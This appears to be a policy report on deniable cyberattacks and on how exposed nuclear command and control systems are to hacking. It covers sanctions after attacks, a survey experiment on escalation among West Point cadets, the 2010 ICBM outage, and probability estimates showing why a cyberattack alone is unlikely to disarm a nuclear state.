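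The punishment for the Polish grid attack, which was blamed on Russia's FSB, went largely to people with no stated part in it. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists 24 targets, including senior GRU officers, people connected with a password-stealing tool and staff of a pro-Kremlin media company, but describes none of them as FSB. The EU sanctioned nine people and four entities, and its *Cyber / Russia* statement also mentions GRU officers but no FSB officers. France said it would summon the Russian ambassador, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. The British announcement also said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, whereas CERT Polska described the half-million as heat customers.

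"These accusations are always baseless", Peskov said in AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026), adding that Russia had never heard any evidence. He also said that Russia had adapted to tens of thousands of sanctions and that these would not change its policy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the attacks on Poland came five years after the EU first imposed sanctions for attacks on a power grid, which suggests that those sanctions did not deter Russia much.

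### Volt Typhoon and the denial of an intention

Investigators sometimes find intruders before they do any damage. In May 2023 Microsoft and the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies exposed a group of Chinese hackers they called Volt Typhoon. The group had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, including some on Guam, a Pacific island with large US military bases. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They judged that it was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war with the United States.

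Their case rested on what the hackers did with their access. A water company has few secrets worth years of spying, and the hackers showed an interest in the systems that control equipment. This is reasonable evidence of motive, though weaker than destructive code would have been. The hackers caused no power cuts, so the victims had no damage to retaliate for, and the US responded mainly with warnings, technical advice and a court-approved operation to remove the hackers' code from hundreds of routers.

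China denied that the group belonged to it. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center attributed the activity to criminals and accused American agencies of inventing the rest of the story. In private, Chinese officials may have been less firm. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took the remarks as an indirect admission and a warning, although the Chinese side had not plainly said so.

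If that account is right, the private hint let China warn Washington of the damage a war over Taiwan might do in the United States, while the public denial avoided giving Washington a public confession to respond to. An intrusion the victim knows about can deter in a way a hidden one can't. But the warning also encouraged American companies to look for the intruders and throw them out.

### When a government takes the credit

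The United States has begun to give up some of its deniability voluntarily. In 2020 President Trump confirmed that he had authorised a 2018 cyberattack on a Russian company that spread propaganda during American elections. On 3 January 2026, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, much of Caracas lost power. Trump said that most of the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command and Space Command had helped to create a path for the American aircraft.

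In their quoted remarks, Trump and Caine did not admit to using cyber capabilities to cut the power, although Newsmax's *Venezuela Strikes Show Power of US Cyber Warfare* (2026) reported that they had. Trump mentioned expertise without saying what it was, and Caine did not say which effects Cyber Command had produced. The Pentagon gave no specifics. Mark Cancian of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in Fox News' *Inside the lightning US strike that overwhelmed Venezuela’s defenses and seized Maduro* that "we don't really know what cyber did".

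A boast like this can be as hard to check as a denial. Even if bombs or a ground team cut the power, Trump's hint leaves Russia and China wondering whether American hackers can do the same to them. Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund says the risk is that rivals study such disclosures to learn how the United States fights. Hiding American involvement would have had no value that night, because more than 150 American aircraft took part in the operation.

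The CIA went further in September. Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency’s Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela’s Maduro*, reported a speech in which the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited its hackers with a "flawless intelligence picture" that allowed special forces to find Maduro within four minutes of landing. Ellis openly claimed spying, not sabotage, but even that is unusual for an agency that normally neither confirms nor denies.

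### An experiment on how victims respond

The historical cases can't easily settle whether denial restrains a victim, because nobody can observe how NotPetya's victims would have responded if Russia had admitted the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) used a survey experiment instead, in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*. The "gray zone" means hostile acts short of open war. Earlier scholars had disagreed about whether deniable attacks make retaliation more likely, because the victim feels it must deter the next one, or less likely, because punishing someone who denies the act looks unjust. Sukin and Hedgecock expected victims to escalate more often after a deniable attack but to end up at a lower level of violence, which would make both views partly right.

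The argument uses an escalation ladder, on which each rung is a more intense action. Suppose an attack on rung 2 draws a response on rung 4, and an attack on rung 9 draws a response on rung 8. The first victim has escalated and the second has held back, but the second response is much more violent. Going up a step also carries little risk near the bottom, while a government near the top has more reason to be careful because another round could be a disaster. Sukin and Hedgecock place deniable attacks near the bottom, partly because they are less visible.

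Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, most of them in their last two years and due to become army officers. Every cadet read that a small American force was in Somalia to train local troops against pirates and terrorists. An attacker had then crossed the border and struck the Americans in a coastal city, causing four casualties among US soldiers and eight among Somali civilians. Sukin and Hedgecock randomly varied the attacker (the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no stated sponsor) and the type of attack (armed attack or cyberattack). This made six versions, with the same casualties in each.

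The cadets then picked the response they would most like to see from a list of eight. The United States could use armed force, a cyber operation or sanctions against either the state or the insurgents, denounce the attack, or do nothing. Sukin and Hedgecock counted a response as proportional if it matched the attack in both means and target. They counted it as escalation if either the means or the target shifted from the less visible option to the more visible one, for example by answering a cyberattack with armed force or an insurgent attack with a strike on the insurgents' sponsor.

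By this measure, 40.7% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5.0% after an armed attack. Likewise, 27.5% escalated after an attack by insurgents, compared with 13.5% after an attack by the Iranian army. Holding back showed the reverse pattern, at 26.1% after cyberattacks and 43.0% after armed ones. Sukin and Hedgecock scored each answer as −1 for de-escalation, 0 for a proportional response and +1 for escalation, and estimated that cyber means raised the average score by about 0.53. The raw percentages give almost the same number:

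(0.407 − 0.261) − (0.050 − 0.430) ≈ 0.53

Using an Iranian-sponsored group instead of the Iranian army raised the score by about 0.40, and using a group with no stated sponsor raised it by about 0.39.

The responses were milder in absolute terms, however. When the Iranian army was the attacker, 27% of cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran. When the attacker was a group that Iran sponsored, only 7% did, although 71% of the cadets who read that version thought the group had strong ties to Iran. After an attack by a group with no stated sponsor, 72% wanted to hit the group and 8% wanted to hit the state they suspected. Cadets mostly cited proportion and deterrence as their reasons. A few worried about how a response would look, including one who wrote that "we cannot necessarily prove this" and that the United States would seem in the wrong if it attacked Iran.

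In the experiment, using a proxy protected the sponsor far more than using cyber means did. After controlling for the cadets' backgrounds and opinions, support for any military response against a state was about 32 percentage points lower when the attacker was an Iranian-sponsored group instead of the Iranian army. Cyber means made no statistically significant difference to support for any military response, but cut support for the most intense option, an armed strike on a state, by about 8 points. The effect of cyber means may have been small partly because the cadets were told who had carried out the attack. A real cyberattack may leave the victim unsure, and the experiment did not test how much that doubt would protect the attacker.

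### How much the ladder explains

The finding about escalation depends heavily on how Sukin and Hedgecock counted it. An armed attack by the Iranian army is already at the top of their scale on both counts, so a cadet who read that version could not escalate at all. The fairest response to this problem is to compare the cadets with people choosing at random from the same list, which Sukin and Hedgecock did. For attacks by the Iranian-sponsored group the results were:

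| Means of attack | Who chooses | De-escalate | Match | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Cadets | 16% | 30% | 54% |
| Cyberattack | Random choice | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Armed attack | Cadets | 43% | 48% | 9% |
| Armed attack | Random choice | 57% | 14% | 29% |

If the cadets had chosen at random, escalation would have been 14 points more common after the cyberattack. The actual gap was 45 points, so the list of options accounts for less than a third of it.

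A second problem is that the scale can label the same response differently depending on the attack. A cadet who always wants to hit the insurgents with armed force would count as matching an armed attack by insurgents, escalating after a cyberattack by insurgents, and de-escalating after an armed attack by the Iranian army. Since all six versions had the same casualties, a fixed response would make some sense. Part of the result may therefore mean only that the cadets did not treat a cyberattack that hurt people as much less serious than an armed one.

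The result still matters to an attacker who hopes that a cyberattack will draw nothing worse in return, because a third of the cadets preferred to answer a cyberattack with armed force. Only 12% preferred to answer an armed attack with a cyber operation.

### What victims have done outside the laboratory

Studies of real disputes find less escalation. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict between only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states from 2001 to 2011. Most of it was minor, and most rivals held back from doing worse. According to Schneider, scholars of this school explain the restraint by arguing that cyber operations give governments more room to bargain, provoke less anger than bombs, and may harm the attacker itself because civilian and military networks depend on each other so much.

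A government that knows who attacked it may still prefer a quiet response. In a study of cyberattacks in the Gulf, cited by Sukin and Hedgecock, Abramson and Baram found states choosing ways to save face and calm things down even when they were very confident about the culprit. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes and the United States reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead.

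In survey experiments published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack, even when the attacks had similar effects. They describe this as a firebreak, a gap that keeps a conflict in cyberspace from spreading to other kinds of fighting. Much of the apparent disagreement with the cadet results comes from comparing how forceful the responses were overall, rather than how they changed with the type of attack. Like the public, the cadets wanted somewhat less violence after cyberattacks. Cadets, like officers, also favour force more than the general population does, according to other research.

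The firebreak has not always held. In May 2019 Israel stopped an attempted cyberattack, then bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes, so bombing one more target added little to the danger. In 2022 Albania cut diplomatic relations with Iran and expelled its embassy staff over a destructive attack on government systems, which Iran denied carrying out. Russia has not faced as heavy a diplomatic penalty for any single attack in the table. Using proxies may be riskier than launching cyberattacks. Wilkenfeld and colleagues, also cited by Sukin and Hedgecock, found that crises involving proxies were more likely to escalate, even when the proxy's first move was non-violent.

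Neither kind of evidence covers the case that worries nuclear planners. Each cadet chose a single response to one hypothetical scenario, with no chance to see what the enemy did next, and junior officers do not decide whether to attack a foreign state. Sukin and Hedgecock picked Iran partly because it has no nuclear weapons, which made a conventional strike on it believable. A nuclear-armed opponent might make the victim more cautious or more afraid of waiting. The real attacks hit power stations, companies and a sporting event, and caused little or no known loss of life, which gave governments good reason to be patient. None is known to have interfered with the warning systems or weapons of a nuclear-armed state.

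## Where is nuclear command and control exposed to cyberattack?

Outsiders cannot inspect a nuclear arsenal for weaknesses, but they can work out which parts would matter most if hacked. Schneider does this by treating an arsenal as three linked networks: the sensors and analysts that watch the enemy, the weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and the command posts and communications that deliver orders. She argues that earlier writers overlooked the shape of these networks, which affects how hard an attack would be, how far the damage would spread, and whether the attack would be more likely to lead to deliberate escalation, inadvertent escalation or accidental use.

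### Hubs and shared systems

A network consists of nodes, such as radars, bombers and command posts, and the links between them. Schneider compares networks by whether they depend on a few large hubs with few links between them or on many small nodes with many routes between them, and by whether nuclear and conventional forces share the same network.

A centralised network may collapse when it loses a single hub, whereas the internet has many small nodes and keeps working after a great many of them fail at random. Suppose a hacker has a one in ten chance of disabling any particular command post. If a country has only one post, the hacker has a one in ten chance of disabling its whole command network. If it has three, and each needs a different exploit, the hacker must succeed three times and the chance falls to one in a thousand. If all three run the same software, one exploit may work on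 all of them, and the chance rises back towards one in ten. Governments still choose hubs for nuclear forces because hubs are faster, cheaper and easier to control.

A centralised network that serves only nuclear forces carries the highest chance of deliberate escalation. A state that breaks into one knows what it has hit and can expect the damage to be wide and lasting, so it may be tempted to launch while the enemy cannot respond. If the network also serves conventional forces, the main danger is inadvertent escalation, because its hub is a valuable target in a conventional war.

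A network of many small nodes shared with non-nuclear forces carries the highest chance of accidental nuclear use. Each node is worth little to an enemy, but the network is so complicated that an intrusion in one part may have unforeseen effects elsewhere. The most resilient design has many small nodes that serve only nuclear forces, but it is also the least efficient and the most expensive.

Schneider draws these hypotheses from network theory and does not test them against past crises. The four outcomes also overlap. For example, a government that fears losing its only hub may put its forces on alert, which also makes an accident more likely.

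### Warning, weapons and orders

For most of the Cold War, the United States relied on a few satellites to detect missile launches, and these were rarely used for conventional operations. Losing them would have been a disaster, but anyone fighting a conventional war was unlikely to attack them by mistake. Today many satellites, aircraft and ground stations collect data for both nuclear and conventional purposes and send it to a small number of processing centres.

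Hacking a single sensor would achieve little, because analysts who compare many sources can usually spot the one that disagrees. Hacking several types would require a separate exploit and separate access for each. Schneider makes exceptions for a sensor that is the only one able to see a particular launch site, and for a large batch of sensors from a single supplier.

A processing centre is a better target. Cutting its communications would often require getting physically close to them. She thinks the most capable states might be able to disrupt its building so that staff could not work there, but backups would soon restore it. This attack would suit only a government that meant to launch nuclear weapons during the short interruption, so any escalation would more likely be deliberate. In a conventional war, an enemy might also attack the centre because it helps to direct aircraft and ships,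 which makes inadvertent escalation more likely.

Nuclear forces have become more centralised since the Cold War. Arms treaties, smaller budgets and the high price of modern bombers and submarines have left the United States and Russia with fewer of both. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, and France divides its weapons between submarines and aircraft. The fewer types of launch platform a country has, the more it would suffer from a fault in the navigation or communications of one whole type.

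A hidden weakness in a component that many nuclear weapons share would be worse still, because a state that was sure it could make its enemy's weapons fail might risk a first strike. But it would have to infiltrate the enemy's supply chain years in advance, and Schneider considers such operations extraordinarily rare. She worries more about vehicles with both nuclear and conventional jobs. An enemy has good reason to attack a bomber that drops conventional bombs, but if the bomber's instruments suddenly fail while it is on nuclear alert, its crew may have little time to decide whether a war has begun. Attacks on these vehicles therefore make inadvertent escalation and accidental use more likely.

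States deliberately keep the number of command posts small. Adding more would make the network harder to disable, but it would also give more people a chance to order a launch without authority. Command posts are the hardest of these targets to reach, and a state that could disable its enemy's posts would have the strongest incentive to strike first.

The communication links between command posts and forces are more varied. An attacker has to be within range to intercept a radio link, and then usually has to break its encryption. Satellite links are easier to find because their ground stations tend to stay in one place. Cables on home territory are the most secure, but a commander has to be able to reach one to use it. Some of these links also carry conventional orders, so attacks on them are more likely to lead to inadvertent escalation or an accident than to a planned first strike.

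### Why false data is worse than a shutdown

Schneider considers attacks that corrupt data a greater threat than attacks that switch systems off. When a system goes dead, staff notice and turn to a backup. They may not notice false data for some time, and once they do, they have to ask what else is wrong. She expects the problem to grow as software combines more sources in ways that operators don't fully understand, because even a small manipulation could make them distrust everything on their screens. Dense networks are harder to destroy, but operators can more easily be led to distrust them. A decade earlier, the political scientist Andrew Futter defined cyberattacks broadly enough to include those on the information that operators use to make decisions (*Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, 2016).

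Warning crews already spend most of their time dismissing harmless signals. American warning satellites detect about 8,000 bursts of heat a year, or about 22 a day, and only about 200 of the 8,000 are missile launches (Borja 2019, *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing in the U.S. ICBM Force*). The rest include wildfires and sunlight reflecting off water. Crews generally have three minutes to make a first judgement (Dunnmon 2017, *Nuclear Command and Control in the Twenty-First Century*).

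To fake an attack, a hacker would have to fool the satellites, the radars and the staff at the sensor sites at the same time. Spreading doubt about the warning system is much easier, since a single forgery that staff discover may be enough. This is a good reason to take Schneider's ranking seriously, but it also complicates her conclusion that false data could lead to a launch. She acknowledges that people have so far been very cautious about nuclear false alarms, especially when they suspected a cyber weakness. A leader who distrusts the warning system might just as easily ignore a real attack.

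The danger she describes is therefore mostly indirect. A government that no longer trusts its warning systems may loosen control over its weapons, as players did in her wargames, and a minor fault could then lead to what she calls accidental use. A launch that a leader ordered because of false data would instead count as inadvertent escalation.

Schneider also describes attacks on command posts and on the weapons themselves as the most dangerous. This is consistent with her ranking data attacks first only if she ranks them by how likely they are to succeed, rather than by how much harm each would do.

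### The fifty missiles that went silent

Early on 23 October 2010, crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for about 45 minutes. That was one-ninth of the American land-based missile force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010). The outage remains the best-documented failure of its kind, although no hackers were involved.

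Five underground launch centres controlled the missiles and took turns communicating with them over a shared line. Any of the five could take over if another failed. That night a circuit card in one centre's computer came loose by about a sixteenth of an inch, and the centre began transmitting out of turn. This jammed the line for all five, so none of the other centres could take over. Security cameras showed the missiles still in their silos, and guards then spent several hours inspecting every site.

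The Pentagon played the incident down. In its press service's account, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010), an Air Force spokesman reported no sign of malicious causes. Officials added that an airborne command post could still have launched the missiles if the president had ordered it. But Borja points out that the crews had also lost the ability to block an unauthorised launch command sent by another route. Anyone sending such a command would have needed codes that even the crews do not hold in full.

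The fault resembled a cyberattack in two ways. The failure of one small part cut off communication with a whole squadron because the backups shared a line with it, and for a while nobody knew the cause. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which drew on Air Force transcripts and emails, quotes a colonel as writing that "the weapon system was kicking our butt". A deliberate attack might have looked the same for the first half hour, but the incident does not show whether an outsider could have caused it.

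The Air Force had already seen the same problem twice, in June and August 1998. Investigators recommended changes to the way technicians installed the cards, but the Air Force never made some of those changes. The official report on the 2010 failure concluded that making them might have prevented the failure or made it less severe. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on a fix.

### What inspectors found

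President Obama asked for a wider review of whether hackers could interfere with the land-based missiles. Investigators finished their 88-page report, code-named Red Domino, in December 2011, and it is still classified. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, wrote in 2017 that it had found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack. His article, reprinted by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, attributes the findings to officials involved in the investigation. Robert Morris, a retired Air Force colonel who co-wrote the report, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Unlike Blair, Morris had direct knowledge of the review, but he had also helped to run it. The two men may also have disagreed about what counts as a serious flaw.

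Most public reviews cover military systems in general. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, concluded in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) that the United States "cannot be confident" its critical computer systems would work under attack by a sophisticated and well-resourced enemy, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to Borja, the report also found that nobody had yet done a full cyber inspection of the arsenal beyond the land-based missiles. In 2017 the board was still asking for a programme to certify nuclear forces and their command system against cyberattack.

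The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) describes tests in which people playing the enemy took control of weapon systems under development relatively easily and mostly undetected. The auditors did not name the systems, but Borja reports that they later confirmed they had studied nuclear ones. This doesn't show that the testers took over a nuclear weapon, or that the same methods would work from outside on a system in service.

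Borja also describes weaknesses in particular parts of the command system. In 2015 tests of new satellite terminals that carry both nuclear and conventional war plans, equipment faults garbled some emergency messages and kept others from arriving. In 2016, official documents showed that nobody had completed a test of how well the main warning satellites would resist hackers. In 2018, the Pentagon's inspector general found that managers of both programmes had skipped some of the checks meant to keep an enemy from tampering with parts before delivery. Borja thinks these weaknesses could give an attacker the information needed to plan something more serious, but she does not think any one of them would let an attacker launch an American missile.

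The best-known recent break-in at an American nuclear agency fell well short of compromising nuclear command and control. In July 2025, hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's document-sharing software to get into hundreds of organisations, including the National Nuclear Security Administration, which designs, builds and maintains American warheads. The Department of Energy, which oversees the agency, said the attack had affected a very small number of systems. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, reported that the hackers were not known to have taken any sensitive or classified information. The agency doesn't transmit launch orders, so even a deeper intrusion would have threatened the secrets of warhead design more than the ability to fire. Microsoft blamed Chinese hackers, including two groups it said worked for the state, and China denied involvement.

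### Replacing old equipment

Most of the American command system dates from before the internet, as Matteucci (2021) observes in *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*. Until 2019, part of the system for sending messages to the forces still used eight-inch floppy disks. Some generals have presented this age as a strength, because old machines have no internet connection and often use software that few hackers know.

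Borja argues that old systems can still be attacked. Floppy disks are hard to find and hold little data, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. Pentagon testers examined some decades-old military systems widely believed to be safe and found that later updates, which the original security plans hadn't covered, could give attackers a way in. Systems isolated from the internet can be infected too. In 2008 a computer worm turned up on secret and top-secret Pentagon networks, probably because an authorised user had brought it in by mistake.

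New equipment has different weaknesses. Commercial parts are cheaper and do more, but each may contain work from manufacturers in several countries, and buyers can rarely detect a hidden feature inside a chip. Commercial software also needs frequent updates. The Air Force plans missile maintenance weeks or months ahead, so a known flaw may go unfixed longer in a missile than in an office computer. Britain's navy put a version of Windows XP on its nuclear-armed submarines, and Microsoft ended security updates for it in 2014, though the submarines reportedly had special safeguards.

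The Defense Science Board advised in 2017 that new nuclear weapons should not be "networked by default", according to Federal News Network. Futter told VICE News that operators who don't understand their computers may find it harder to recognise a false report. These are good reasons to connect as little as possible, but weak reasons to keep the old machines, whose spare parts are running out. Protection is cheapest to build in at the design stage, so the current replacement programme is the best chance to do it, and mistakes made now would be expensive. Matteucci recommends designing the new system on the assumption that intruders will get in.

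### What outsiders cannot check

US officials have given very different impressions of the risk. In 2013 the head of US Strategic Command said he was "very concerned" about a cyberattack on nuclear command and on the weapons. In 2017 Lieutenant General Jack Weinstein, a senior Air Force officer for nuclear policy, told VICE News "I'm not concerned" when asked about hacking. Each may have been right about the part he knew best, but neither could publish the evidence. A commander who admits to doubts may get money for repairs, but he may also encourage an enemy.

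The public record covers only faults that somebody found and disclosed. Much of what outsiders know about the 2010 failure comes from documents obtained and published by Jules Zacher, a lawyer who campaigns for openness about nuclear weapons. Russia and China have no equivalent of GAO publishing critical audits of their weapons, and campaigners there are unlikely to get such records from the military. The larger number of known American faults is therefore not evidence that the American system is weaker. Russian or Chinese intelligence may know of American weaknesses that the Pentagon has missed, and American intelligence may equally know of weaknesses that Russia or China has missed, but anyone who finds such a weakness has good reason to keep it secret.

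Rankings of which countries are most exposed depend more on reasoning than on evidence. Lindsay considers the United States, Russia and China to be at moderate risk, because they have large retaliatory forces or good cyber defences but also face capable opponents. He thinks the most dangerous pairing is a small arsenal with weak cyber defences against a stronger nuclear power that is good at hacking, such as North Korea against the United States. A small arsenal probably has fewer command posts and fewer types of missile, so one successful attack could disable more of it. But North Korea also has few connections to the outside world, which gives hackers fewer ways in. Outsiders don't know how many North Korean command posts can send launch orders, or whether the country's missiles share components.

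## Could a cyberattack disarm a nuclear-armed state?

A cyberattack on its own would be very unlikely to disarm any nuclear-armed state, but it could make a missile attack on a small arsenal more likely to succeed. To disarm a state, a cyberattack would have to break its weapons or stop the order to fire from reaching them. It would have to work against almost the whole arsenal at once, since a few surviving warheads could still destroy several cities. No state is publicly known to have tried this.

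### What the attacker would need

An attacker would have to know the state's whole nuclear system, including its backups. Overlooking one squadron of missiles or one spare radio could ruin the plan. Some of the necessary knowledge, such as what a submarine captain would do after a week without messages from home, isn't on any computer. The knowledge also goes out of date. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) point out in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that whether any operation is feasible depends on the hardware, software and working practices in place at the time of the attack.

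The attacker would also need access to every route by which an order could travel, from buried cables to relay aircraft. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reports that in the 1990s the United States discovered a backdoor (a hidden way in) to a naval system that broadcast launch orders. An intruder might have used it to interfere with orders to submarines, but the missiles in silos had other links.

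The attacks would have to take effect at about the same time, because the first failure would put everyone else on guard. Since each type of weapon needs its own exploit, the attacker would have to keep many exploits working while the owner updated software and replaced parts. Suppose an attack depends on 20 exploits, and routine maintenance has a 5% chance of closing each one in a given month. The chance that all 20 still work is about 36% after one month and 13% after two. The attacker can replace the ones it loses, perhaps faster with AI, but only if it notices that they have stopped working.

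The effect would also have to last. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that disabling an enemy's networks temporarily would achieve nothing important by itself. The enemy would recover and, expecting an attack, rush to ready its weapons. Its repairs would also make much of the attacker's intelligence useless, so the attacker would have only one chance. Half an hour of disruption might give the attacker's missiles time to reach the enemy's silos, but it would achieve little against a submarine on patrol, which can fire weeks later.

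Above all, the attacker would need to be confident beforehand that everything would work. A satellite can photograph a destroyed silo, but a missile with sabotaged electronics looks the same from above as one that works. The attacker could test its code on a replica, but couldn't be sure the replica matched the real system. A full rehearsal on the enemy's own system would reveal the attack. A failed cyberattack usually wastes some money and effort, but failure here could bring nuclear retaliation.

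### How reliable the attack would have to be

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons, and an attacker can disable each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average, five weapons still work. The chance that none does is

0.95^100 ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

If each attempt to disable a weapon succeeds or fails independently, an attacker who wants a 90% chance of disabling all 100 weapons in an arsenal would have to disable each one with probability 0.9^(1/100), or about 99.9%. Few complicated machines are that reliable on first use. The table shows the chance of disabling every weapon in arsenals of different sizes.

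| Chance of disabling each weapon | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 1,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Some of the surviving weapons would break down or be shot down by missile defences. If each has an 81% chance of arriving once fired, as in the example at the start of this report, about four of the five would get through, and the chance that none did would be 1.6%. Even if the attacker had a 99% chance of disabling each weapon, there would be a 56% chance that at least one arrived.

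An attacker that goes after the command system has fewer targets. If orders can travel by five routes and the attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each, it has a 59% chance of blocking all five, which is far better than its chances against 100 separate weapons. But if there is a sixth route the attacker doesn't know about, its chance of stopping the order may be close to zero.

### A flaw that every weapon shares

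The calculation changes if all the weapons contain the same faulty part. One fault can then disable many weapons or channels at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Suppose the attacker has found such a flaw and thinks an attack using it has a 70% chance of working. The attack will disable either all 100 weapons or none. On average it disables 70, fewer than the 95 in the earlier example, but the chance of disabling every weapon rises from 0.6% to 70%.

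The attacker would also run a 30% risk of facing all 100 weapons, probably after launching its own. It couldn't test the flaw first, because it would find out whether the flaw worked only by starting the war. The 0.7 probability of success would therefore be a guess, and if one adviser put it at 0.9 and another at 0.5, no experiment could safely settle the disagreement.

Schneider suggests that shared computer chips or reliance on the same navigation satellites could create weaknesses of this kind. Reliance on satellites is probably the less serious weakness, because interfering with navigation would make weapons less accurate, which matters a great deal against a missile silo but much less against a city. Some weapons also navigate entirely with their own instruments, which makes them less precise but leaves no outside signal to attack.

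A flaw planted in a chip would have to escape notice for years. Armed forces regularly test-fire missiles without nuclear warheads, and a fault that was always active would probably show up, so a saboteur would want it to stay dormant until the war. But a signal to activate it would have to reach missiles in silos and submerged submarines, which brings back the problem of access. Setting a date in advance would avoid the need for a signal, but would commit the attacker to a day chosen years earlier.

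An attacker might also target the laboratories that look after the warheads. The United States has not carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1992, so its scientists rely on simulations, stored data and non-nuclear experiments to judge whether the weapons would work. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) describes how subtle changes to programs or databases could corrupt those judgements. The threat that is hardest to counter is an employee with the right clearances who makes such changes deliberately, although the laboratories have many safeguards against this.

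Tampering with the data might lead scientists to approve a bad part for many warheads, or to lose faith in good ones. Neither result would suit an attacker planning a first strike, who would need to know how many weapons will fail and when. The known break-ins have also been much less serious than that. In 2020 investigators found that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many American agencies used. The Department of Energy reported that the code had reached only its business networks.

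A defender can protect itself by using different components in different weapons, as Lindsay recommends, although he notes that this makes the weapons and communications much harder to fit together. If an arsenal has three types of weapon, and the attacker has a separate attack on each with an independent 0.7 probability of success, the chance of disabling all three is 34%. If one type has no flaw that the attacker can use, a cyberattack cannot disable the whole arsenal.

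### Weapons that can fire without a new order

Submarines are the hardest weapons to disarm, because an enemy has to find them before it can destroy them and has few ways to reach their computers at sea. CSIS's *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus* cautions that no nuclear system is invulnerable, not even a submarine isolated from unsecured networks. Stuxnet reached an isolated network at Natanz, possibly on an employee's USB drive, so a capable state could plausibly infect one submarine in port. Infecting every submarine and hiding the infection through months of maintenance and patrols would be much harder.

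Cutting a submarine's communications may not prevent it from retaliating. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the crew can fire without a code from London. A hacker who disabled all of Britain's transmitters might cause the captain to open the letter. American crews need a valid order from outside the submarine to fire, so they depend more on their communications.

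A government can also authorise commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cuts them off from its leaders, as President Dwight Eisenhower did for certain commanders in the late 1950s. Under North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces, an enemy attack that endangers the command system is supposed to trigger an automatic and immediate nuclear strike. Outsiders don't know whether North Korea has set this up, but an attacker would still have to consider that hacking the command system might cause the launch it was meant to prevent.

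The Soviet Union built a more elaborate backup called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. It entered service in 1985 and was meant to ensure retaliation if a surprise attack killed the leadership. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, explained that the leaders would switch it on during a crisis. Its sensors would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes of light, ground shocks and radiation. If they detected these signs and contact with the General Staff was lost, the authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. The officers could fire special rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces. Yarynich said the officers would make the final decision, although some popular accounts describe a machine that would start a nuclear war with no human involved.

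Perimeter makes a disarming cyberattack much harder, because an attacker who cut the ordinary links would also have to disable the sensors, the bunker or the rockets. A cyberattack without any nuclear explosions would not trigger it, but the leaders would probably still be alive and could try other ways to send an order. General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but its present condition is secret. Like predelegation, Perimeter reduces the leader's control over the weapons.

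### Canopy Wing

The best-known plan to cut a nuclear power's command links is Canopy Wing, an American plan that outsiders know about mainly from enemy spies. East German intelligence sources described it as a secret programme of the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet command systems, including those that controlled nuclear forces. An East German officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a source in NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay list the reported methods, which included short-circuiting equipment with tiny carbon fibres, blocking communications just before an attack, destroying command bunkers with precision weapons, and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines. According to Lindsay, Warsaw Pact officials who learned of the plan said that it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines".

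Most of these methods were electronic warfare or bombing rather than hacking, and the spies may have mistaken research for a finished plan. Gartzke and Lindsay think it unlikely that the United States seriously planned to disable Soviet command links without also destroying the nuclear forces. Canopy Wing is therefore better evidence that planners want to combine such methods with a missile strike than that they expect to disarm an enemy with these methods alone. Gartzke and Lindsay also think it reasonable to assume that the United States has since added cyberattacks to its options. This is plausible, but they infer it from past US behaviour.

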